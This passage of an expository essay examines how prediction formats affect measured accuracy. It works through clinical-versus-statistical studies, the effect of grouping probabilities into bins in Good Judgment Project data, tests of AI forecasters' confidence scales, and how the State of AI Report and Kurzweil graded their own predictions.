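| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

Across all 343 patients, the scale was right for 81% and the psychiatrists for 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for everyone would have been right for 41%, only slightly worse than the psychiatrists did.

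Wittman's table shows what percentage of the patients with each outcome, such as full recovery, the scale or the psychiatrists had placed in that category, whereas Burgess's figures for the parolees show what percentage of the men he expected to fail did fail. No single row of Wittman's table is enough to judge a forecaster, since calling every patient "unimproved" would score 100% in the last row and zero in the others.

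A hit rate ignores the order of the five steps. If a patient recovers fully, predictions of "much improved" and "unimproved" both count as misses, although the first is one step out and the second is four. One remedy is to replace the five categories with four yes-or-no questions: whether the patient improved at least slightly, reached at least "improved", reached at least "much improved", and recovered fully. A prediction that is one step out gets one question wrong, and a prediction that is four steps out gets all four wrong, so their Brier scores, averaged over the questions, are 0.25 and 1. Meteorologists use a score built this way, the ranked probability score, which also works when the forecaster spreads probabilities over the steps.

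Wittman's hit rates don't show how far off the misses were, but they do limit the possible average error. The psychiatrists missed about 190 of the 343 patients. Their average error over all 343 was 0.55 steps if every miss was by one step, and 1.85 if every miss was as large as the outcome allowed. The scale missed about 65, so its limits are 0.19 and 0.61. The two ranges barely overlap, so the psychiatrists could have matched the scale only if nearly all their misses were small and nearly all of the scale's were as large as possible. The scale, which had the higher hit rate, very probably had the smaller average error too.

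Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier prognoses influenced the staff who judged the outcomes. This would have raised the psychiatrists' hit rate, which was still the lower one.

### Students' grades on an eight-point scale

Sarbin (1943) compared college counsellors' predictions of first-term grades with those of an equation that used only a student's rank in high school and score on a college aptitude test. The students were 73 men and 89 women who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put their numbers into the equation, which had been fitted to an earlier group of students. The counsellors, four out of five of whom had doctorates, also had the results of interest, personality and further aptitude tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, notes from a preliminary interview, and an interview of their own. They predicted grades on an eight-point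 scale.

Sarbin measured success by correlation, which is 1 when predictions and results lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in grades that the predictions account for. The counsellors' correlations were 0.35 and 0.69, and the equation's were 0.45 and 0.70. Pollock's copy of Meehl's table is missing its column headings, but Grove and Meehl report that the equation accounted for 8% more of the variance among the men. Since 0.45² − 0.35² = 0.08, the first figure in each pair must be for the men.

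Meehl's book calls the difference between the methods not significant, while Grove and Meehl call it significant for the men. The book's description looks safer, because with 73 students, each of the men's correlations has a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as the gap between them. Both methods predicted the same students' grades, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than those standard errors suggest, but probably not precise enough to settle whether the methods differed in accuracy.

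An eight-point scale is much finer than "success" or "failure", but it doesn't record how sure the counsellor was. A counsellor who was confident of an average result and one who was torn between a very good and a very bad result could both choose the middle of the scale. Sarbin's counsellors gave only their best guesses, although he had argued in *Clinical psychology* (Sarbin, 1941) that a diagnosis is meaningful only if it predicts, and that a prediction is a statement of probability, whether it comes from an equation or from clinical experience.

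Correlation also ignores calibration. If every counsellor had predicted grades one level too high, the correlations would have been the same. A study by Melton, which Pollock also quotes from Meehl, shows that counsellors do make this kind of error. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students and overestimated them. Their mean error was significantly larger than that of a two-variable equation. Three of the fourteen did better than the equation, but not significantly.

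### What it costs to split a scale in two

Could coarse answers have caused the experts' poor results? A standard calculation gives an idea of how much they can lose. Suppose that a predictor, such as a counsellor's private estimate of a student's grade, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the counsellor reports only whether it is above or below the median. The best number to put on each half is its average, and for a normal distribution these averages are

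±√(2/π) ≈ ±0.80

Replacing each estimate with the average of its half leaves a variance of

(√(2/π))² = 2/π ≈ 0.64

The other 36% was variance within the halves, which grouping also removes from calibrated forecasts. If grades rise linearly with the original estimate, the split multiplies the correlation by 0.80 and the explained variance by 0.64. A correlation of 0.5 would fall to 0.4, and the explained variance would fall from 25% to 16%.

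The 64% figure assumes that the values are normally distributed. If they are evenly spread, a split down the middle keeps 75%. A normal distribution loses more because it has long tails, and a split puts its most extreme values in the same half as values close to the average.

The position of the cut matters as well. A cut that separates the top 20% of a normal distribution from the rest keeps 49% of the explained variance, and one that separates the top 10% keeps 34%. Burgess's table isn't normally distributed, but cutting it into groups of 110 and 890 men kept 44% of its discrimination. Adding categories helps quickly at first:

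| Categories | Explained variance kept, with the best cuts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 8 | 97% |

Splitting both the predictor and the outcome at their medians weakens their correlation more than splitting only one. If the two variables are normally distributed with a correlation of r, the correlation after both splits is (2/π) × arcsin r. A correlation of 0.5 therefore falls to 0.33, and the explained variance falls from 25% to 11%.

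By this standard, grouping lowered the correlations of Sarbin's counsellors only slightly. If they used all eight levels well, undoing the grouping would raise their correlation from 0.35 to 0.36 for the men and from 0.69 to 0.70 for the women. That would close the already small gap with the equation for the women but barely change the gap for the men. Even if the counsellors had used only two levels, split at the median, the correction would raise the men's correlation to 0.44, just below the equation's 0.45.

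In another study that Meehl described, the experts had to answer yes or no, while a statistical index kept its full range. Skilled readers of case files rated features of clients from their first interviews, and the index, a crude one, combined these ratings. On 47 new cases, it correlated 0.52 with whether the client later made progress. The same readers' direct yes-or-no predictions of progress had no validity. Splitting the index at its median would have made the comparison fairer, but its correlation would still have been above 0.4.

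### "Maybe", "no prediction" and the count of 136 studies

Meehl's 1954 book covered 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the mechanical method did about as well as the clinical method or better. A critic showed in 1955 that the exception's statistics were inflated, and Grove and Meehl say it should have counted as a tie.

Their own article summarizes a much larger meta-analysis of 136 studies, with 617 comparisons between the two methods. The analysts excluded comparisons in which experts could "reserve judgment" but the formula had to predict every case, because the experts could have avoided the hardest cases. Burgess's psychiatrists present the same problem, and "cannot decide" verdicts on technology predictions raise a similar one.

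The analysts kept a study when its description showed that a third category meant an intermediate level of certainty. They coded yes as 1, maybe as 2 and no as 3, and correlated the codes with the outcomes. This recovers some of the information in "maybe", but it assumes that "maybe" lies exactly halfway between the other two answers. Suppose an expert says yes to 40 cases, maybe to 20 and no to 40, and the event happens in 80% of the yes cases, 80% of the maybe cases and 20% of the no cases, so that "maybe" means the same as "yes". The 1-2-3 coding gives a correlation of 0.54 (ignoring its sign), but replacing each code with the category's observed frequency would raise it to 0.59. The coding also doesn't supply the probabilities that the experts left out.

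The analysts also sorted the studies' results into three categories. They converted hit rates and correlations to a common scale, took the median difference between the methods in each study, and called the study a tie if that difference was smaller than 0.1 in either direction. They describe this cutoff as somewhat arbitrary. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to hit rates of 50% and 60%, or to correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the clinicians. Those 8 are 5.9% of the total, slightly above the "not more than 5 percent" that Meehl gave in a 1996 preface to his book.

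Individual studies show how much detail the cut discards. Wittman's scale was right 81% of the time and the psychiatrists 45%. The difference is about 0.39, nearly four times what a win requires, but it still counts as one win. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which loan officers and a formula had to pick out the firms that would go bankrupt. The loan officers were right 74% of the time and the formula 82%, a difference of about 0.097, which counts as a tie. Sarbin's results for men alone would count as a win for the equation, with a difference of 0.12, and his results for women as a tie, with 0.02. The median of the two is 0.07, also a tie.

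The way the original researchers recorded their results could also turn a win into a tie. Two methods whose predictions correlate 0.50 and 0.57 with the outcome are right at the 0.1 cutoff between a tie and a win. If the researchers had split the predictions and outcomes at their medians and reported hit rates, the same methods would have scored 66.7% and 69.3% (assuming normal distributions), a difference of only 0.03 on the common scale. To reach 0.1, the better method would have needed a correlation of 0.72. Some of the 64 ties may therefore conceal real differences. These could favour either side, but most probably favour the formulas, since the clear results did so by 64 to 8.

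An earlier summary, based on statistical significance, found that the mechanical method won in about three fifths of the studies and tied in about two fifths. Grove and Meehl think it was fair to count ties in favour of the formula, because formulas generally cost less to use. That rule is reasonable for a clinic deciding which method to pay for, but it mixes cost with accuracy.

### Could coarse recording have decided the contest?

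*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, says that his early conclusion in favour of statistical prediction has held up extremely well. Recording predictions in coarse categories could undermine that conclusion if it mostly put the experts at a disadvantage. In some studies it did, because the experts chose among a few categories while the formula's predictions were not rounded.

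If only the clinicians gave coarse answers, that would cast doubt on a result only when the formula won, which is what usually happened. Grove and Meehl discuss a bias in the other direction. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more. The extra information could only help them, so it is a reason to doubt a result only when they won.

The effect is reassuringly small, though. A median split reduces the correlation by a fifth, and using four or five levels well reduces it much less. Dawes and colleagues report a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers rated prisoners' prospects under supervision and risk of future crime on four- or five-point scales. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. The largest correlation between any rating and any outcome was 0.06, while a model using three background facts reached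 0.22. Even if the interviewers had really used only two levels, correcting for that would raise their highest correlation to less than 0.08.

A more serious problem with the Pennsylvania study is that the interviewers influenced which prisoners' outcomes could be observed. The parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases and released 85% of the prisoners. The follow-up could only cover released prisoners, so it probably left out those the interviewers considered most dangerous. If those prisoners would have done badly after release, the ratings were better than they looked. Better scales would not have fixed this, because prisoners who were not released had no parole outcomes to compare with their ratings.

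Formulas also did better in studies where the experts had no such handicap. Melton measured errors by their size instead of counting hits. The loan officers had to choose exactly 30 of 60 firms, so they could not skip the difficult ones, and the formula's answers were marked right or wrong just as theirs were. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings was modestly related to survival. The pathologists had recorded useful information about the slides but lost most of its value when they combined it in their heads.

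Coarse recording probably made the experts look somewhat worse in some studies, and letting them skip cases made them look better in others. Neither effect seems large or consistent enough to explain the overall result. Aegisdottir (2006), introducing a later meta-analysis in counselling psychology, notes that clinical judgement and formulas can also work together. A clinician can record an impression of a client's suicide risk as a number on a rating scale, and a formula can combine that number with other information.

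These studies don't show whether probabilities or categories are better. Wittman's scale predicted better than the psychiatrists, but the two weighed the evidence differently, so the result can't be credited to the form of their answers. In Pennsylvania, the coarser measure did better. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the seriousness of the crime had a correlation of 0.27 with interviewers' graded ratings of assaultive potential and 0.45 with a simple yes or no on past heroin use. A relevant yes-or-no fact can be more useful than a finely graded opinion with no bearing on the outcome. To measure the effect of the categories themselves, a researcher would need to have one person judge a set of cases as probabilities, then group those probabilities into categories and score both versions.

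## How fine a scale forecasters can use

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) scored 888,328 probability forecasts by 1,832 people before and after grouping the forecasts into categories. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for geopolitical forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. All 380 questions were yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

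### From "we judge" to seven official terms

Friedman and colleagues chose numbers of bins that match the ways intelligence analysts express uncertainty. A report that says "we judge" that something is true tells readers little more than which side of 50% it falls on, so it uses two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, at least when analysts use "confidence" to mean probability. Official guidelines use seven. A 2015 directive defines them as follows:

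| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Other intelligence guidelines divide the scale into seven equal parts, so Friedman and colleagues tested that version too. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, for example, every forecast became 25% or 75%. They then calculated how much this changed each group's average Brier score on each question, as a percentage of the original score. The table gives the mean change across questions, with the median in brackets:

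| Group | Original Brier score | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Official seven terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 (0.121) | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 (0.162) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
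| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The untrained individuals worked alone, while the trained teams had taken a one-hour course in probabilistic reasoning. The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

Every group lost accuracy under every scheme, but most of the loss disappeared with seven bins. The untrained individuals lost about as much on average as a hypothetical calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. That forecaster's Brier score would worsen by 12.5% with two bins, 5.6% with three and 1.0% with seven.

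The official terms did better than seven equal bins for most groups, although they would lose about twice as much accuracy if forecasts were evenly spread. This is probably because 19% of the tournament's forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. Seven equal bins turn a forecast of 0 into 7.1%, which adds a penalty of 0.005 if the event doesn't happen. The official scale turns it into about 3%, which adds less than 0.001. The official scale's narrower bins at the ends leave "likely" and "unlikely" to cover 25 percentage points each.

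A two-bin scale especially penalizes people who say 50%, because it has no option for a forecaster with no opinion either way. Friedman and colleagues moved such forecasts up or down at random, which raises their expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.3125.

All these figures apply only if readers translate each word into the right number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. Rounding to midpoints doesn't account for misunderstandings like this, so a verbal scale can reduce accuracy more in practice than the table shows.

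### Why the superforecasters' percentages are so large

The superforecasters' 562% is an average of the percentage changes on each question, not the change in their mean score. A 562% increase would raise the mean from 0.093 to 0.62, but a forecast of 25% or 75% never scores worse than 0.5625. Questions with tiny starting scores can dominate the average. If a group gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, its Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, an increase of more than 15,000%, although the difference is only 0.06. If the same group gives 30% to another event that doesn't happen, rounding to 25% improves its score by 31%, which hardly affects the average.

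The medians are a better guide to a typical question, but low starting scores affect them too. Nobody can score better than 0.0625 with two bins, even by choosing the right side every time. The superforecasters' median score was 0.032, so two bins must have worsened their scores on at least half of the questions.

Multiplying each group's median percentage loss by its median score gives a rough estimate of its absolute loss. With two bins, this is about 0.016 for untrained individuals, 0.030 for trained teams and 0.045 for superforecasters. By this estimate, superforecasters lost about three times as much as untrained individuals, whereas their mean percentage loss was 37 times as large. With the official terms, the absolute loss is about 0.001 or less for every group.

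Some of the loss comes from labelling each bin with its midpoint, not from the grouping. Relabelling well-calibrated forecasts of 97% as 75% worsens their expected Brier score from 0.029 to 0.078, or by 166%, which is more than the superforecasters' median loss with two bins. Friedman and colleagues also tried labelling each bin with the average of the forecasts in it, and report that their findings held. The midpoint labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though they probably explain part of the superforecasters' largest losses.

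### Extreme forecasts that rounding improved

The results were less one-sided at the ends of the scale. Friedman and colleagues repeated the test separately in each of seven equal bins, using both the Brier and logarithmic scores. For the logarithmic score, they changed forecasts of 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite penalties.

For forecasters as a whole, rounding the forecasts in the two outermost bins improved the mean logarithmic score by 1.1% and the median by 7.5%. It worsened the mean Brier score by 3.4% but improved the median by 0.5%. Rounding worsened both scores in the other five bins. For superforecasters, however, rounding in those two outermost bins worsened the median Brier score by 32% and the median logarithmic score by 55%.

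The extreme forecasts were evidently too confident. Rounding moves a forecast of 1% to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest bin. This improves the expected Brier score if such events happen more than 4.1% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. For the logarithmic score, the break-even rate is 3.2%. If events given 1% happen 3.5% of the time, rounding therefore improves the logarithmic score but worsens the Brier score. As with Eve's forecasts earlier, any gain comes from assigning more accurate probabilities, not from merging the forecasts.

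### The threshold of precision

Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts on each question into more and more bins until a statistical test no longer showed that rounding had worsened the median score. They call that number of bins the *threshold of estimative precision*. The threshold averaged 6.1 bins across 375 questions and exceeded seven for 42% of them. When calculated for individual forecasters, it averaged 11.3 bins among superforecasters.

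In a regression that controlled for several characteristics, an average forecaster with no training or team had a threshold of about three bins. Training added 0.7 bins, teamwork added 0.4, and being a superforecaster added 5.6. Education, numeracy, thinking style and a habit of giving numbers that weren't multiples of 10 made no clear difference.

The weakness of the threshold is that it depends on a significance test, which detects smaller losses when it has more data. Take the calibrated forecaster with evenly spread probabilities again. Rounding into k bins costs 1/(12k²) on average, while the resulting change in score varies from one forecast to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.24/k. With n settled forecasts, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level will typically detect the loss only if

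k < √n / 4.65

Under a test of means, which is simpler than the study's test of medians, the forecaster's threshold would be about three bins after 200 forecasts, six after 800 and twelve after 3,200, with no change in skill. The number of questions people had answered was one of the strongest predictors of their threshold, but Friedman and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from practice and how much from the longer record.

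With a threshold of six, a seventh bin could therefore still be useful, but the record was too short, or the forecasters not good enough, for the test to detect the loss from using only six.

### Words, numbers and longer horizons

Everyone in the tournament answered in percentages. Friedman and colleagues point out that the project did not randomly assign some people to answer in words or confidence levels, so the study compares the original percentages with rounded versions of them. They argue that rounding is a close enough substitute, because an analyst who chooses between "likely" and "very likely" must already have a rough probability in mind. A randomized experiment would also be hard to score, since one person may use "high confidence" to mean 70% and another may use it to mean 90%.

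That is a fair defence of rounding as a way to measure lost information, but it doesn't settle whether the form of the question changes how people think. Being asked for a number might make them look up past frequencies, or it might make them spend time on decimals that they should spend reading the news. Rounding the answers afterwards can't detect either effect.

Time horizons are a bigger problem for applying these results to AI milestones. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, with a standard deviation of 80 days. Friedman and colleagues set aside 109,240 easy forecasts, which were near-certain and came within two weeks of closing, and split the rest into three equal groups by horizon. The results were similar in each group, so last-minute forecasts don't explain the benefit of precision. But every question had to close during the study, whereas the 2022 forecasts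 about the Mathematical Olympiad were made about three years ahead.

Forecasters who know less about a distant event should generally stay closer to the base rate, so their forecasts should vary less. Grouping forecasts into coarse bins would then lose less information over several years than over several weeks. However, many distant milestones start with low probabilities, where even a small difference can matter to a reader or to the logarithmic score. The tournament data aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

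### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding is an awkward way to test precision. In a small set of forecasts it can improve the score by luck, and the result also depends on the scale. *confidence confusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that rounding probabilities, odds or log-odds gives very different answers. Log-odds are defined as

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Rounding a forecast of 0.4% to the nearest percent gives 0, which carries an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event happens. Rounding its log-odds of −5.52 to the nearest half gives −5.5, which is still 0.4%. Log-odds also separate changes that look alike as percentages. The Effective Altruism Forum post *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* shows that going from 50% to 55% changes the odds from 10:10 to 11:9, while going from 94.5% to 99.5% changes them from 189:11 to 1990:10.

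Another way to estimate precision is to add random noise to the forecasts. The tester converts each forecast to log-odds, adds a random number from a range centred on zero, converts the result back to a probability and scores it. The tester repeats this many times, then widens the range and starts again, until the average logarithmic score has worsened by a set amount, such as 0.01. The width at that point is the estimate of precision, and a smaller width is supposed to mean more precise forecasts.

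On real records, this method gives a width of 1.19 for Metaculus, 1.32 for PredictionBook (a site where people record personal predictions) and 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's individual forecasts. With a width of 1.19, a 50% forecast can move anywhere between 36% and 64%, and a 95% forecast between 91% and 97%.

Unlike rounding, noise makes the score worse smoothly as it increases. Unfortunately, it does so whether or not the forecasts contain any information. The logarithmic penalties for "no" and "yes" always differ by exactly the log-odds:

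−ln(1 − p) − (−ln p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Noise that averages zero leaves the average log-odds unchanged, so it worsens both penalties by the same amount, whatever the outcome. The method would therefore still return about 1.19 if someone randomly shuffled all of Metaculus's resolutions.

What it does measure is how close the forecasts are to 50%. For moderate noise of width w, the logarithmic score worsens by about w²/24 times the average of p(1 − p), so a loss of 0.01 corresponds to

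w ≈ √(0.24 / average of p(1 − p))

For the ten milestones in the first example, this gives a width of about 1.27 for Ana and 1.16 for Ben. By this measure, Ben is the more precise forecaster, even though he gave his higher probabilities to the milestones that AI missed. The difference between Metaculus and PredictionBook likewise suggests only that Metaculus forecasts were closer to 50% on average.

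Noise is more useful in a simulation. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* starts with known true probabilities, generates 1,000 outcomes from them and tests whether a noisy forecaster scores significantly worse than a perfect one, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. The original forecasts are right by construction, so adding noise destroys information, and the simulation shows how much must be lost before a test can detect it. With a real record, the tester is trying to find out whether the digits were informative, and rounding, though clumsy, is better suited to that because its effect does depend on what happened.

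### What a rough judge's second decimal is worth

In 2015, Mellers and others ran a simpler rounding test on the tournament's forecasts. Superforecasters scored significantly worse when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest 10 percentage points, while other forecasters did not until the rounding reached 33 points. In the data that Friedman and colleagues used, 49% of forecasts were already multiples of 10, and another 25% were other multiples of 5.

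Rounding can make forecasts less accurate even when the loss is too small to detect. Suppose a milestone has a true probability of 43%, and a rough judge's answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The judge's average squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. Rounding each answer to the nearest 10% adds about 0.1²/12 = 0.0008, raising the total to 0.0108, because rounding doesn't reduce the judge's own error. So rounding makes this judge slightly less accurate, even though the judge can't reliably tell 42% from 44%. Detecting this loss of accuracy would take more than 3,000 settled forecasts with outcomes as uncertain as this one.

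The idea that people have a fixed number of mental levels also has a logical problem. If someone's forecasts carried no information within any span of 10 points, events given 5% and 15% would happen equally often, as would events given 15% and 25%, and so on up the scale. Events given 5% and 95% would then happen equally often too, and the person would have no skill. A forecaster who can distinguish widely separated probabilities must therefore be able to distinguish some that are within 10 points of each other, even if the record is too short to show which.

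A forecaster hesitating between 10% and 15% can reasonably say 12%. If readers might think this figure is unusually accurate, the forecaster can add how far it would probably move after another day's work. This tells readers more about the uncertainty than rounding to 10% would.

Fine numbers don't by themselves show skill, since someone can add a random digit to every forecast without learning anything. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) repeats a finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters favour steps of 1% and typical forecasters steps of 10%, but adds that finer numbers don't automatically improve Brier scores.

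### Tests with AI forecasters

Developers often tell AI forecasters to be precise. *AlphaBet* (2026), a system for forecasting events, instructs its model to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 and describes this precision as "where forecasting skill lives". An experiment on earlier models gives little reason to expect such instructions alone to help much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 questions. A prompt that warned against a bias towards round numbers worsened the Brier score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so the models may have had little detailed knowledge to express.

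Unlike the Good Judgment Project, *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) changed the response scale. It asked language models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, each of the six main models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct.

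Dai and Wang then tried coarser scales, adding a seventh model. They measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the model's ability at the task, with 1 meaning that it used all the available information. The averages across the seven models were:

| Scale | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

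The 0–20 scale was best for every model, and the 0–5 scale was worst. Each step on the 0–20 scale equals 5 percentage points, and three quarters of the human tournament forecasts are also multiples of 5 percentage points.

However, the measure may exaggerate the disadvantage of the coarsest scales. It splits confidence into "high" and "low" at a cutoff. With the cutoff at 90%, only the top answer counts as high on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, while both 19 and 20 count as high on the 0–20 scale. The experiment also concerns confidence in answers that were already right or wrong, so its results may not apply to forecasts of future events.

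To find out whether an AI forecaster's fine distinctions are informative, researchers have to compare them with outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) does this with a statistical model that attributes differences in Brier score to bias, information and noise. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to outcomes. The method assumes that normally distributed signals underlie the forecasts, so its results are estimates.

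Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model on 7,076 past questions, rewarding each copy with a different proper scoring rule, and tested them on 965 others. The copies trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score had nearly equal Brier scores, 0.1648 and 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 before training. But the Brier-trained copy improved mainly through better information, while reduced noise contributed much more to the log-trained copy's improvement than to the Brier-trained copy's. They suggest that a noisier forecaster can still be attractive when users can average several of its forecasts. Averaging lets independent errors cancel out, which rounding a single forecast does not do.

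## Scorecards that mark predictions true, partly true or false

Friedman and colleagues could round the tournament forecasts because every forecaster had given a percentage. Many published predictions about AI don't include a percentage. An author states that something will happen, and a year or a decade later someone marks the statement true, partly true or false.

The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions this way since 2019. As of its 2026 edition, it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The score is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit and 67% if they count as full hits. The report publishes the first two figures.

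### What a partial is worth

The choice matters most for the predictions made in 2025, half of which ended as partials:

| Year of prediction | Hits, partials, misses | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3, 1, 4 | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 2021 | 4, 0, 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2024 | 5, 2, 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2, 5, 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All eight years | 33, 13, 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

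The team's worst year on record is 2025 if partly true predictions earn no credit, but it is level with 2023 and 2024 if they earn full credit. Judging whether the team's foresight got worse in 2025 therefore requires first deciding how much credit a partly true prediction should earn.

In the report, the forecasters mark a prediction partly true if it named the right event but the wrong size, the right trend but the wrong company, or a threshold that AI approached but did not cross. They advise readers to treat these verdicts "with appropriate suspicion" because they are grading their own predictions. They publish a reason for every verdict so that others can check it.

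The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives reasons for its marks, and they show that hits deserve some suspicion too. In 2021 the authors predicted that small hybrid models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The record was 90.88%. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it missed both conditions, but the authors marked the prediction a hit. In 2019 they predicted that a quantum-computing breakthrough at Google would lead to at least five new startups in quantum machine learning. The breakthrough came, but they counted about four startups and marked the prediction a partial.

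The authors also say that they never edit a prediction after publication. But a note on the scorecard shows that in the 2024 edition they broadened one prediction, which then became a hit, to cover a large AI company either acquiring or building an AI chip company.

Some predictions marked partial were still undecided. In 2023 the authors predicted that a US election inquiry would target a generative AI company, and a year later they marked this a partial, writing "Not yet, but there's still time". They marked another 2023 prediction, that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, as a miss, with the comment "Not quite yet". One of the five partials for 2025 concerned the effect of opposition to data centres on the November 2026 elections, which had not taken place when the report came out. These undecided partials each count as half, whereas Burgess's psychiatrists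 left doubtful parolees out of their count.

Adding a probability to each prediction would not have settled how to score the ones that turn out partly true. Suppose a forecaster thinks a prediction has a 40% chance of being true, a 30% chance of being partly true and a 30% chance of being false. To get the best expected Brier score, the forecaster should report 0.40 if partly true counts as false, 0.55 if it counts as half true and 0.70 if it counts as true. The reported probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster knew the rule. One solution, as with Wittman's five outcome steps, is to score two yes-or-no questions: whether the prediction will be at least partly true and whether it will be fully true.

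### Confidence and difficulty

The State of AI Report argues that its 48% hit rate should not be compared to coin-tossing, because most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. It adds that someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would "score well and say nothing".

That is a fair defence, but readers can't check it because the authors never said how unlikely they thought the events were. If they gave their predictions an average probability of 30%, they should have expected about 21 hits, and getting 33 means they were underconfident. If the average was 70%, they should have expected about 48 and were badly overconfident. The published record is compatible with either, and a probability beside each prediction would have shown which was true.

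Not all the predictions were long shots, either. At least five said that something would stay much as it was or fail to happen:

- NVIDIA's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its market position.
- NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm.
- Global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments.
- Deep learning would face no major alternative.
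- No self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. (Waymo, the leader, drove 1.45 million.)

Four of these were hits and one was a partial. Without them, the strict hit rate would have been 45% instead of 48%. With twenty more equally safe predictions, all hits, it would have been 60%.

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded old predictions by futurists and technologists. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims and making very conservative predictions. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, scored 50%, although Luu judged his general picture of the future quite accurate. A reader who wanted to know where the software industry was heading would have learned more from Yegge.

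To correct for difficulty, an evaluator needs both the forecaster's probability and a second one for the same milestone, from a base rate or a rival forecaster. A calibrated forecaster who gives 95% to a series of near-certainties has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, which hardly anyone could match on hard questions. If the rival also says 95%, the two scores are equal whatever happens, so the safe prediction gives the forecaster no advantage. If the forecaster gives a long shot 40% and the rival gives it 5%, the forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.54 if the event happens and worse by 0.16 if it doesn't.

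### One book, three lists of predictions

The State of AI Report says that its misses had "timing, more than direction" in common. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The report marked this a miss in 2019 and did not change the score, though by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions are the best-documented earlier case, takes a different view of predicting something too early.

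Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who argues that information technology improves exponentially, described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He has graded the 2009 predictions himself at least twice. In the earlier count, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he rated 102 of 108 right, with 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct". In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions in the book's 2009 chapter and rated 127 right (115 correct and 12 essentially correct), 17 partly correct and three wrong.

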